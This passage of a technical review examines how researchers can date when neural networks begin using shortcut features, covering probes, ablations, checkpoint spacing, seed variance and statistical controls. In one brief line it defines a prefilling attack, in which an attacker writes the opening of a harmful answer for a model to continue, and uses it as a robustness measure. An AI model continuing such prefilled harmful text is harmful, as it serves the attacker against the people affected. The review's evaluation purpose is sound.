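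Suppose the core feature always agrees with the label. Li shows that any positive correlation between the shortcut and the label in training still makes the shortcut's weight, w_S, positive. With a penalty on large weights, the best-fitting classifier has a positive w_S that is smaller than the core feature's weight, w_Z. Changing the shortcut from +1 to −1 therefore changes the score but never its sign. An effect trajectory based on the logit margin would show that the classifier uses the shortcut, while one based on accuracy would stay at zero, even on a test set where the shortcut is always flipped.

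Errors become possible when the core feature is unreliable. Let its correlation with the label be γ in every dataset. Once the shortcut's training correlation exceeds γ, the best-fitting classifier follows the shortcut alone. Its error rate on a test is then higher than that of the core feature by

(γ − ρ_test) / 2

where ρ_test is the shortcut's correlation in that test. In Li's example, γ is 0.55 and the training correlation is 0.80, which gives these accuracies:

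| Data | Following the core feature | Following the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Training, correlation 0.80 | 77.5% | 90% |
| Test with correlation 0.70 | 77.5% | 85% |
| Test with correlation −0.30 | 77.5% | 35% |

The same classifier is more accurate than the core feature alone on one test and less accurate than guessing on the other. A researcher who tested it only at a correlation of 0.70 would find no point in training at which the shortcut lowered accuracy.

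The model describes the weights that best fit the data, not the course of training. It therefore distinguishes the conditions under which the shortcut is used from those under which it fails, but doesn't show when either happens. Its closest substitute for time is the amount of data. If a learner picks whichever feature better fits n training examples, Li gives a lower bound on the probability that it picks the shortcut. In this example, the bound is 54% for 100 examples and 99% for 600. The abrupt switch between features also comes from having only two binary inputs.

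### When the shortcut comes first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow the course of training in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, updates the weights after each small batch of examples. Each of their examples is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two numbers differ. This exclusive-or (XOR) relationship is the core feature, and it is fairly hard to learn because neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

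The network has two layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as its output weight. Before that, some neurons push the output in the wrong direction.
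2. The shortcut weights grow exponentially until the network follows the shortcut on almost every input.
3. For most of training, the shortcut weights grow more slowly, and the core weights barely grow at all.

During the exponential phase, the core weights can grow at a similar rate to the shortcut weights, but the shortcut starts ahead by a factor of roughly √d, or ten when there are 100 inputs. After this phase, the network classifies most examples correctly and confidently, so the loss provides little gradient for learning the XOR rule.

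LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong. This happens even when the network is trained on roughly as much data as it would need to learn the XOR rule if there were no shortcut.

Here, the network encodes the shortcut before training, because its random starting weights already respond slightly to it. The network starts using the shortcut almost as soon as training begins. Flipped-test accuracy has no early peak because the network never learns the core feature. The peak-OOD procedure would probably select an almost untrained network, as in Carroll and colleagues' runs with the fewest tasks.

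The proof covers only very strong shortcuts, where the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation for one neuron. In that calculation, the margin that comes from the shortcut alone settles at

m = ln[(1 − λ)/λ]

With 5% exceptions, m is 2.94, the same size as the log-odds that capitals contribute in the sentiment data. At that point, the neuron's confidence matches how often the shortcut is right. The loss is still well above zero, so the core weight keeps growing, and it overtakes the shortcut weight after a time of about

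ln(√m / c) / [2λ(1 − λ)m]

where c is the starting core weight and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If c is 0.001, reducing the exceptions from 10% to 5% makes the wait 44% longer, and reducing them to 1% makes it about 4.6 times as long. A short run could therefore end with the shortcut in control even though a longer one would have learned the core feature.

In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, several neurons began to learn the XOR rule around step 500. When exceptions were common enough, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Some neurons specialised in the XOR rule, but others still responded mainly to the shortcut and still fed into the output. A recovery in OOD accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network has stopped encoding the shortcut, or even stopped using it.

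### The angle between two probes

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) tested three shortcuts, one of them very similar to the capitals in the sentiment example. Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. In up to 99% of the training examples, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The second shortcut put "Speaker 1:" before positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. The third used MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the number of words the two sentences shared predicted the answer.

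After every 10% of training, Singh fitted two linear probes at each layer, one for the label and one for the shortcut, and computed the absolute cosine between their directions. A cosine near zero means that the network represents the two separately. Singh hypothesizes that a shortcut does the most harm when the directions align in the later layers, because the shortcut then pushes activations along the direction that separates the labels.

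The speaker prefix is a control. Probes decode it perfectly or almost perfectly, but Singh reports a low cosine and less harm to accuracy. For 99% shortcuts, the table gives the approximate range of the cosine across the later layers in Singh's plots, and the final gap between accuracy with the shortcut present and accuracy on clean or balanced data.

| Shortcut | Cosine, Llama | Accuracy gap, Llama | Cosine, Gemma | Accuracy gap, Gemma |
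|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.255–0.275 | 51 points | 0.31–0.34 | 39 points |
| Speaker prefix | 0.09–0.15 | 30 points | 0.08–0.14 | 15 points |
| Shared words | 0.10–0.15 | 15 points | 0.06–0.11 | 14 points |

The capitals fit the hypothesis. The other two shortcuts, the speaker prefix and shared words, do not fit it well. Their cosines overlap in both models, but the speaker prefix did twice as much harm as shared words in Llama. In separate runs with five times as many training examples as the sentiment runs above, the cosine for the speaker prefix ended below 0.01, which is closer to what the hypothesis requires.

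The clean test may also explain part of the contrast between capitals and speaker prefixes. SST-2 sentences are all in lower case, as were all of the positive training reviews but only 1% of the negative ones. By Matton and colleagues' formula, lower case therefore multiplies the odds of "positive" by 100 for every clean test review. Llama's clean accuracy of 49.0% is about what it would get by calling every review positive, and it might still rank the reviews quite well. A missing speaker prefix was equally rare for both labels in training, so it should not favour either one. The capitals could therefore lower accuracy on this test more than the prefixes do, even if the angle between the probes had no effect. Measuring AUROC or using a flipped test would help settle the question.

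The experiment also does not show when the shortcut formed. The first probe came after 10% of training, which was only about nine weight updates in the sentiment runs, and the cosine for capitals in Llama hardly changed after that. The alignment might have formed during those nine updates, or the model might have had it before fine-tuning. Probing the model before fine-tuning would have distinguished these cases. Singh says that a rising cosine sometimes comes before the loss of robustness, but the plots show accuracy only against the share of shortcut examples, not over training, so they do not show which came first.

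The probes are another source of uncertainty. In the sentiment runs, Singh fitted them on at most 100 examples, but each layer of these models has over 1,000 activations, which means many different directions could separate the examples equally well. If letter case and sentiment were correlated within the probe set, that correlation alone would tend to align the two directions. All runs used one random seed, 42, according to the paper. An appendix adds curves for three more seeds, but they are labelled "illustrative" in the plot titles, so it is unclear whether they come from separate training runs.

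A cosine compares two probe directions, and the classifier may use neither, so it isn't a causal test either. Singh comes closer to one by adding a training penalty that discourages the alignment. Clean or balanced accuracy then rose for capitals and shared words, and hardly changed for the speaker prefix. The gain was exactly 10.0 percentage points in both models and both tasks, which is a surprising coincidence and a good reason to wait for a replication. Even if replicated, the gains would show that the penalty helps, but not when the network began to use the shortcut.

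### When the explanation stops changing

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributes to an output. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracks these estimates during fine-tuning and looks for the epoch after which they stop changing much. The method gives each word or word fragment in a text a share of the total attribution and compares the ranking of the shares with the ranking one epoch earlier:

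drift = 1 − rank correlation between the two sets of shares

Averaging over 500 fixed validation examples gives one drift value, Dₜ, for each epoch t after the first, which has no predecessor. The stabilization point is the first epoch t at which the average of Dₜ and Dₜ₊₁ is no higher than the median drift of the whole run.

Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models on two tasks for five epochs, with three seeds for each combination of model and task. In a second set of runs, 80% of the training examples began with an artificial trigger token that revealed the label. The stabilization point was epoch 3 in all 24 runs, with and without the triggers. Dhayalkar takes this as evidence that explanations stabilize early.

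The rule would have returned epoch 3 in any five-epoch run with steadily falling drift. Such a run has four drift values, and their median is the average of the middle two:

median = (D₃ + D₄) / 2

At epoch 2, the rule compares the median with (D₂ + D₃)/2, which is higher because D₂ is larger than D₄. At epoch 3, it compares the median with (D₃ + D₄)/2, which is the median itself, so the condition holds. The rule gives epoch 3 for drifts of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and also for drifts of 0.40, 0.39, 0.38 and 0.37, even though the explanations in the second run have barely begun to settle.

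If drift fell steadily over nine epochs, the rule would return epoch 5. It generally picks a point about halfway through the run, so training for longer moves the supposed stabilization later. A threshold fixed before training would avoid this. Without one, the repeated result of 3.0 shows little more than that drift tended to fall.

The share of attribution on the trigger tokens is more useful for studying the shortcut. In the runs that Dhayalkar plots, it peaks near epoch 3, while accuracy on trigger-free validation data remains high. A researcher who stopped training at the stabilization point would therefore get a checkpoint near this peak, where explanations can be stable but still wrong.

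The validation data contain no triggers, so they test the models without the shortcut. Training on data with triggers lowered the models' best validation scores by a modest 1.3 to 4.4 points. The plots show one representative seed per setting, and an attribution only estimates a token's influence. Deleting the trigger from the same examples at each epoch and recording the change in the output would directly test when the models used it.

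### Predicting the accuracy gap

In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) precisely defines the fall in OOD accuracy and tries to predict it from training measurements alone. The task is to classify images of handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. Each training image has a coloured pixel in the top left corner that always identifies the label, and the OOD test uses the same kind of image without it.

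Monin trained many copies of a small convolutional network for up to 12,000 steps and measured both accuracies after every step. Persistent degradation begins at the first step where

|accuracy with the pixel − accuracy without it| > 0.05

provided that the gap also exceeds 0.05 in at least 81 of the next 90 steps. This is close to the definition of onset used for effect trajectories. The images with and without the pixel correspond, so the gap is also the effect of removing the shortcut from the input. It therefore shows that the network uses the pixel by that step, though a margin-based measure might detect the use earlier.

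A simple classifier then predicted whether degradation would begin within the next 200 steps. Its inputs came from the preceding 100 steps and excluded OOD accuracy. They were the current value, mean, spread and slope of quantities such as the training loss, the size of the gradients and weights, and the network's confidence. The table compares two versions of the classifier. A version given only the training step was right half the time, the same as guessing.

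| | Recent history | Current values only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions in held-out runs | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Correct predictions in two new sets of runs | 0.72 and 0.71 | 0.61 and 0.63 |
| False alarms in runs that never degraded | 0.03 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The recent history clearly matters, and most of the improvement in correct predictions comes from the mean alone. But the false alarms are not negligible, since a rate of 0.03 amounts to about 350 steps of false warnings in a full run of 12,000. The two new sets also included only six and ten runs without degradation.

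The predictor transferred poorly to a different kind of network, a small multilayer perceptron, where its accuracy fell to 0.58. A version that used only the network's confidence and uncertainty scored 0.65 there, about the same as on the original type of network. A version that used only the weights and gradients scored 0.38, worse than guessing.

Monin's selection of runs also limits the result. Comparing the period just before degradation with earlier ones required at least 500 steps (less than half an epoch) before the gap opened, so Monin excluded runs that degraded sooner. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory suggests that a network should often learn a strong, simple shortcut first, and Monin's coloured pixel is as strong as a shortcut can be. The excluded runs may therefore include the most typical cases of shortcut learning. The experiment still provides evidence that a late accuracy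 gap can give some warning in small networks with a single planted shortcut.

None of the predictor's inputs identifies the pixel, so a researcher could not learn from a correct warning which feature was about to cause the trouble. The researcher could still use the warning to save checkpoints more often before the gap opens, so that more are available for later interventions.

### Changing training at a chosen time

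Another way to study timing is to change training for a limited period and see whether the outcome changes. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) does this with weight decay. It trains a small transformer to apply two rearrangements of 16 symbols in succession. The transformer sees 45 of the 64 possible pairs of rearrangements in training, and the OOD test uses the other 19, which require it to combine rearrangements it has seen only in other pairs.

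Ali trained for 20,000 steps and applied weight decay either throughout or in a single 5,000-step window. The decay was four times as strong when limited to a window, so the total amount was the same.

| Steps with weight decay | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.151 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.151 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.931 |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.735 |
| All 20,000, at a quarter of the strength | 0.912 |

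The same amount of weight decay had no visible effect at the start of training and a very large one later. Windows of 2,000 steps gave a similar pattern, with scores of 0.103 early, 0.847 in the middle and 0.503 late. These are averages over three runs, but the difference between the early and middle windows is much too large to dismiss.

Ali concludes that a limited period determines whether the transformer learns to combine the rearrangements or memorises the pairs. The results for the late window do not fit this conclusion well. Ali writes in the introduction that weight decay in the last 5,000 steps leaves accuracy at chance, but the measured accuracy was 0.735. Weight decay worked less well when applied late, but a transformer that had already trained for 15,000 steps without it could still learn a mostly general solution in the last quarter of the run. The paper's theoretical account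 predicts that weight decay works best once memorisation is complete but the general solution is still developing, and that it has no effect if it starts after that period.

The claim of a sharp starting boundary also needs another experiment. Moving the window's start from step 0 to step 100 raised average accuracy from 0.151 to 0.607, and moving it to step 400 raised it to 0.928. The window always lasted 5,000 steps, so its end also moved, from step 5,000 to 5,100 and then 5,400. The improvement might come from leaving out the first steps or from adding the later ones. Comparing windows from 0 to 5,400 and from 400 to 5,000 would separate the two explanations. Results also varied widely between the four runs with a 100-step delay, with a standard deviation of 0.27.

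The effect persisted with a different optimizer and, more weakly, in a four-layer transformer. It did not appear in a modular arithmetic task, where constant weight decay worked better, or in SCAN, a language-like task that the transformers never learned to generalise on. No experiment included a planted shortcut.

For the sentiment classifier, a closer equivalent would be to put all the training reviews in one letter case for a few epochs and vary when those epochs occur. If this improved the final flipped-test score only when done early, the researcher would have found a period in which the shortcut is easier to prevent. But the network may not start using the shortcut in that same period. Early treatment might work by giving the network time to learn the wording before letter case varies again, while late treatment might work by weakening a shortcut the network already uses.

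### Which date each design establishes

| Design | What it can date |
|---|---|
| Probes at every checkpoint, including the untrained one | When the network encodes the shortcut in a form the probe can read |
| Cosine between the label and shortcut probes, as in Singh | When the two directions line up, which is none of the three events |
| Attribution to the shortcut, as in Dhayalkar | When use may be growing, subject to confirmation by an intervention |
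| Accuracy on inputs with and without the shortcut, as in Monin | When the shortcut lowers accuracy on that test by the chosen margin, and so the latest date at which use could have begun |
| Ablation or patching at every checkpoint, measured by the logit margin | When the network's use of the tested component or direction exceeds the control |
| Changing training for a limited period, as in Ali | When a change to training can still affect the outcome, which is none of the three events |

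A researcher can look for all three dates in one set of checkpoints. For the sentiment classifier, they would fit a letter-case probe, measure how much ablating its direction changes the margin, and score the same reviews with their original and reversed case. If the probe succeeds from the start, the ablation effect appears at epoch 3, and the accuracy gap opens at epoch 8, then the network uses the capitals for the five epochs in between with little visible loss of accuracy.

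## How many checkpoints and training runs are needed

Suppose a researcher saves the sentiment classifier after every epoch and first sees an ablation effect at epoch 3. The effect appeared sometime during the third epoch, but the researcher can't tell from the checkpoints exactly when. The researcher would also miss any effect that appeared and disappeared between two saves. Saving checkpoints at regular intervals is therefore also a form of selection, even though the researcher chooses the intervals before seeing any results.

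Saving checkpoints more often makes it possible to date changes within one run more precisely, but finding out whether that timing is typical requires more training runs. Adding checkpoints and adding runs both multiply the number of interventions.

### Even and logarithmic spacing

A researcher who saves checkpoints evenly, every s steps, can date any event to within s steps. With logarithmic spacing, each checkpoint comes at r times the step of the previous one, so the researcher can date an event to within a factor of r. The last gap then covers 1 − 1/r of the run, or half of it when r is 2 and two thirds when r is 3.

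With 20 saves over a run of 100,000 steps, even spacing leaves gaps of 5,000 steps, and a network can change a great deal in its first 5,000. Logarithmic spacing from step 1 leaves a gap of about 650 steps around step 1,000 and about 45,000 steps before the end. Logarithmic spacing would therefore show an early shortcut well but could miss a late one altogether.

Many studies combine logarithmic and even spacing. The Pythia language models have 154 public checkpoints, at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Carroll and colleagues merged a save every 100 steps with 1,000 logarithmically spaced ones to catch fast early changes and slow later ones. Their logarithmic saves are 1.2% apart, so they are closer together than the even ones until about step 8,300.

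Another approach is to look for visible changes first and analyse only the checkpoints around them. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked grammatical accuracy and the similarity of activations between checkpoints, then chose four checkpoints for each of three language models. For Pythia-1B, these were after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads). The gap between the last two covers almost 99% of training. This is an efficient way to study the early burst of grammar learning, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that internal and behavioural changes need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt. In OLMo-1B, another of the three models, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens while activations kept changing.

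How sudden a change looks depends on the plot's axis as well as the spacing of the checkpoints. On a logarithmic axis, a change between steps 50,000 and 60,000 looks as quick as one between steps 500 and 600, so a slow late change can look sudden. Plotting the trajectory on a linear axis as well is an easy check. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) did this and found that its abrupt changes also appeared on the linear axis.

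### A score that falls to zero and recovers

Both kinds of spacing work best when a network changes in one direction. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found language models that repeatedly changed back. They tested public checkpoints of two open models, OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus.

In one of their tests, the prompt contains 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next problem breaks the sequence, so the model has to do the arithmetic rather than continue the pattern to get it right. OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

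The dip lies between the first and third of these checkpoints, so it is at most 0.04 trillion tokens wide. If a researcher saves every 0.1 trillion tokens, starting at an arbitrary point, the chance that a save falls inside the dip is at most

0.04 / 0.1 = 40%

At least six times in ten, the researcher would see a steady score of about 81%. A save that fell in the dip would still leave its width uncertain, because a single low score between two high ones is consistent with any width up to 0.2 trillion tokens. The spacing must be no wider than the dip to guarantee one save inside it, and no wider than half the dip to guarantee two. Only one OLMo 3 checkpoint scored low in this dip, so the dip may be much narrower than 0.04 trillion tokens. Wen and colleagues remark in a May 2026 blog post, an earlier version of the work, that everything looks fine to anyone who samples only a few checkpoints.

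A sudden zero invites suspicion, and Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for swings of this kind:

- To check for noise in the evaluation, they scored the checkpoints on ten common datasets in the same way, and those scores stayed stable. Sampling error is also far too small to explain the dip, since the arithmetic test has 494 questions and a standard error of about 1.8 points at 81%.
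- To check whether accuracy was exaggerating a small change, they plotted the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The swings remained.
- To check whether the model was jittering from one update to the next, they trained a checkpoint for one more step on randomly chosen training text. Its answer probabilities hardly changed, even at a high learning rate.
- To check whether the weights were swinging around a stable average, they averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints. This reduced the swings but did not remove them.

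The single-step test rules out a change within one update but not a slower oscillation over the many updates between two saves. The second test is convincing for large swings, but a difference in probability is not the same as a logit margin. If two answers share all the probability, moving the logit margin from +2 to −2 changes the probability difference from 0.76 to −0.76 and makes a right answer wrong. A fairly modest shift shared by all the questions could therefore produce much of the collapse.

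Some of the other swings rest on less evidence. One test measures whether the model can work out which historical figure a set of facts describes and then answer further questions about that person. Accuracy on this test moved between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints, but the test has only five questions per person, each sampled 200 times, so changed answers to four questions can move the score by 80 points.

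### Whether the swings are changes of circuit

The blog post describes the two kinds of behaviour as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits". The later paper's abstract refers only to computations, though its explanation is still that general circuits compete with shallow ones for limited capacity. Wen and colleagues did not test this by ablating, patching or steering anything. Their evidence for separate circuits is the models' answers, supplemented by correlations between generalisation and summary measures of the activations and gradients.

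They did change the training data in one experiment, which continued training from an intermediate checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model. The new data were either examples that had coincided with pattern-matching in the original run, examples that had coincided with generalisation, or a random sample. Each selected set stabilised the model in the intended behaviour, while the model trained on the random sample kept swinging between the two. This supports the idea that recent training data influence which behaviour dominates, but the experiment covered only one test and provides little evidence about the components involved.

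The two-weight classifier suggests a simpler possibility, that both mechanisms may be present at all three checkpoints and small changes in their relative strength determine which one controls the answer. Researchers could test this with a short effect trajectory, ablating the sequence-continuing attention heads at 2.17, 2.19 and 2.21 trillion tokens. If accuracy at 2.19 trillion returned to about 80%, the model would still have the mechanism for doing the sum, and the dip would come from a change in the mechanisms' relative strength rather than the loss of a circuit.

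### An argument for picking one good checkpoint

The same study gives some of the best evidence for selecting an intermediate checkpoint. Wen and colleagues used their tests to pick two checkpoints of the larger OLMo 3 model, one that generalised well (at 4.5 trillion tokens) and one that generalised poorly (at 4.9 trillion). They then gave both the same further training and tested them on new tasks.

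| Checkpoint | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) after training on mathematics | Robustness to prefilling attacks after general training |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 trillion tokens | 36.3% | 53% |
| 4.9 trillion tokens | 29.8% | 21% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the other nearby checkpoints sampled, which were the final pre-training checkpoint and one from the later mid-training stage.

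The two checkpoints were chosen on one set of tests and compared on others, so picking a checkpoint that scored high by luck does not explain the gap between them. The 6.5-point difference on GPQA is modest because GPQA has only a few hundred questions, but the 32-point difference on the attacks is large. Still, both checkpoints come from one run and were selected for their contrast.

The best checkpoint also depends on the test. With swapped labels on the prompt examples, accuracy across checkpoints was highly correlated between paraphrased versions of the same film reviews, but the correlation was only 0.43 between two sets of reviews and close to zero between sentiment and topic classification. A checkpoint that peaks on one shifted test may be at a low point on another, so a researcher should check the neighbouring checkpoints and a second test before describing it as the general solution.

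### Every saved checkpoint of one run

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B on predicting the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. At each checkpoint, they ablated the model's 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed, covering 22,176 combinations of component and checkpoint.

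They used six checkpoints, including the first and the last, to choose their settings, and computed their statistics on the other 148. This is a sensible guard against tuning the method to produce a pleasing curve. But the 148 come from the same run, and many are close in training time to one of the six, so they are not a fresh sample.

They asked whether a component's ablation effect changes at the same time as its Fisher trace, which measures how sharply the predictions respond to small changes in the component's weights. Between neighbouring checkpoints, the median correlation between the two changes was 0.51, after allowing for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. But it was still 0.50 when the whole model's typical ablation curve replaced the component's own. Much of the agreement therefore reflects a trend that the components share, so the correlation would be a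 poor way to date the formation of any one of them. A sweep over a single component could not have revealed this, so it is worth tracking some unrelated components as well.

Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so Ji and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling blocks of 16 consecutive checkpoints. The 148 checkpoints contain only about nine such blocks. Saving twice as often would date changes more precisely but would not double the independent evidence that two curves move together.

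Ji and colleagues also repeated the measurements for 33 components on a second set of bracket strings, with very similar results. The curves therefore do not depend on the particular strings, but another training run might still produce different curves. They list the use of a single model and a single synthetic task among their limitations.

### Retraining to save more often

Even 154 checkpoints can be too few if they are too far apart in the part of training being studied. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied how induction heads form. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They considered the 154 standard Pythia checkpoints too widely spaced, so they retrained the four smallest models from scratch with the official settings and data order, saving checkpoints more often while the heads were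 forming.

| Model | Steps analysed for the induction head | Standard checkpoints in that window, after step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1,000 to 1,999 | 1,000 |
| Pythia-31M | 0 to 1,199 | 128, 256, 512 and 1,000 |
| Pythia-70M | 0 to 999 | 128, 256 and 512 |
| Pythia-160M | 0 to 799 | 128, 256 and 512 |

In the smallest model, the whole window falls between two standard saves, so no public checkpoint would date from when the head was forming.

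The finer saves mattered because the experiment measured timing. Chen, Luo and Pan estimated which training examples contributed most to a head, then retrained the models with up to 10% of the examples removed or duplicated. Removing the influential examples delayed or weakened the rise of the head, and duplicating them sped it up. Removing or duplicating random examples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength either way, so a comparison of late checkpoints would have found almost no difference. With saves every 1,000 steps, a 200-step delay would move the onset into a different interval only one time in five.

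All their experiments took about 800 hours on A100 GPUs. That total includes tracing influential examples in two larger models, but they retrained only models of up to 160 million parameters because of the compute required. Retraining a large model from scratch to save more checkpoints will usually be impractical. Resuming from the last checkpoint before the change, and saving frequently until the next original checkpoint, takes less compute. This requires the weights, the optimizer's state and the original order of the data. The resumed run should also match the original at that next checkpoint, because otherwise the researcher is dating an event in a slightly different run.

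Public checkpoints also need to be checked for duplicates. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that the files for one widely copied version of Pythia-2.8B held the same weights, step for step, as the model trained on deduplicated data, so a researcher who compared the two would have counted one run twice. Because the files loaded normally and had plausible sizes, the paper recommends computing a hash of every checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint of the file's contents. Hashes would also reveal a file saved under two different steps, which would otherwise look like a period without change.

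### Differences between training runs

A trajectory from one run reflects only one random starting point and one order of the data, however many checkpoints it includes. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more copies of each of five Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the originals, there are ten runs per size, each with 154 checkpoints. To save computing time, they measured accuracy only at the early checkpoints and at every tenth one after that.

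Training followed much the same broad course in nearly all the runs. Accuracy began to improve around step 1,000, and the information probes could read from the activations increased rapidly until about step 10,000. Individual answers were less consistent between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Two runs can therefore have similar accuracy curves but often answer particular questions differently.

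Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, and only these two had sudden spikes in the training loss. Someone who studied one of the ten at random would have had a one in five chance of picking an outlier. If a fifth of all runs are unusual, five seeds (random starting settings) will include at least one unusual run 67% of the time, and ten seeds will do so 89% of the time. A finding that holds in all of five runs could still fail in up to 45% of runs, at 95% confidence. If it holds in all of ten, that limit falls to 26%.

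This study used behavioural tests and probes, not ablation or patching, so it does not show how much intervention effects vary. They may vary more than accuracy does, since two runs can reach the same score using different components. Li and Sreedhar's two models, for instance, used different attention heads to end sentences.

### What averaging over seeds hides

Researchers often summarise several runs by their mean curve, which can change the shape of the result. Suppose five copies of the sentiment classifier each start to use the capitals abruptly. The effect on the logit margin jumps from 0 to 4 in a single epoch, but at epoch 4 in the first copy, 6 in the second, and then 8, 10 and 12. The mean effect is

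mean effect at epoch t = 4 × (share of runs whose jump has happened by epoch t)

The mean rises to 0.8 at epoch 4, then by another 0.8 every two epochs until it reaches 4 at epoch 12. No individual classifier changed this gradually. The width of the rise measures how much the onset varies between runs, not how quickly a shortcut forms in any of them. Five runs that each changed slowly from epoch 4 to epoch 12 would give a similar mean.

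Averaging across runs also hides dips. If every run spends a tenth of its time at zero, but at different times, the mean curve is about 10% lower throughout. Averaging would therefore make runs that swing like OLMo 3's look like runs of a stable, slightly weaker model.

Plotting each run as its own thin line avoids both problems. Researchers can also align the curves at their onsets before averaging, which preserves the shape of a sharp change. This needs a control, because aligning curves of pure noise at the point where each first crosses a threshold also produces a jump there. Applying the same alignment to the random-direction curves shows the size of that artificial jump.

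### The cost of a sweep and a shortcut for finding onsets

For a classifier with 12 layers, three kinds of intervention and five seeds, one checkpoint per seed needs

12 × 3 × 5 = 180 evaluations

With 20 checkpoints per seed, the number is 3,600. With a full Pythia schedule of 154 checkpoints, it would be 27,720. Adding a random control for every intervention doubles both figures.

A two-stage design could take 1,100 evaluations, less than a third of the full sweep. The researcher could run the full set at five checkpoints (900 evaluations), then follow two promising layers with one intervention at all 20 checkpoints (another 200). Because the first stage selects layers for their large effects, the second should use different reviews. The second stage will miss any layer that matters only between the five coarse checkpoints.

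If the aim is only to date an onset, bisection saves much more. Take 65 checkpoints, which have 64 intervals between them, and an effect that is absent at checkpoint 0 and present at checkpoint 64. The researcher tests the middle one, keeps the half in which the effect must have appeared, and repeats. Each test halves the number of candidate intervals, and 64 is 2⁶, so six tests are enough. For an onset at checkpoint 41, they would go as follows:

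| Checkpoint tested | Effect | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Absent | 32 to 64 |
| 48 | Present | 32 to 48 |
| 40 | Absent | 40 to 48 |
| 44 | Present | 40 to 44 |
| 42 | Present | 40 to 42 |
| 41 | Present | 40 to 41 |

Including the two ends, this takes eight measurements instead of 65. Each layer, intervention and seed needs its own search because the onsets may differ, but the total for 180 curves still falls from 11,700 measurements to 1,440.

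The method assumes that the effect, once present, never goes away. Suppose the effect is present from checkpoint 10 to 40, absent from 41 to 49, and present from 50 on. The first test, at checkpoint 32, finds the effect, so the search moves to the earlier half and reports an onset at 10, although the lasting onset is at 50. An effect present only from 10 to 20 is absent at the first and last checkpoints, so the search would never start. On a curve like OLMo 3's arithmetic score, the reported onset would depend mostly on which checkpoints the search tested.

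Noise can also make the tests wrong. If each has a 5% chance of error, all six are right only 74% of the time, and a mistake at the first step prevents the later steps from finding the true onset. Measuring a few checkpoints on either side of the reported onset, and some at random elsewhere, can help catch such mistakes. If any contradict the result, the researcher needs to measure the whole grid.

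### Fixing the onset rule in advance

A large grid also gives chance more opportunities. With 12 layers and 20 checkpoints there are 240 comparisons between an effect and its control. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁴⁰ = 91%

Requiring the effect to exceed its control at several consecutive checkpoints helps only partly, because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and are tested on the same reviews.

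*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* has a clear example of this problem. Wen and colleagues tested whether measures of a network's complexity predict how well its checkpoints generalise, and for each measure they reported the layer with the strongest correlation. The average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but a random measure reached 0.4 when they chose its best layer in the same way.

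*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) marks an epoch as a transition if any layer's separation of the classes changes by more than 5% of its starting value. Under this rule, measuring more layers can only increase the number of transitions. The study did not test a full range of thresholds, so it is hard to know how much the counts depend on the 5% threshold.

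The control can account for the search if the researcher applies the same sweep to 19 random directions and records the largest effect that each produces anywhere in the grid. The real intervention then counts only if its largest effect exceeds all 19. If the real direction were no different from the random ones, this would happen one time in twenty. The 19 sweeps of 240 comparisons add 4,560 evaluations, while testing a single layer fixed beforehand would add only 380.

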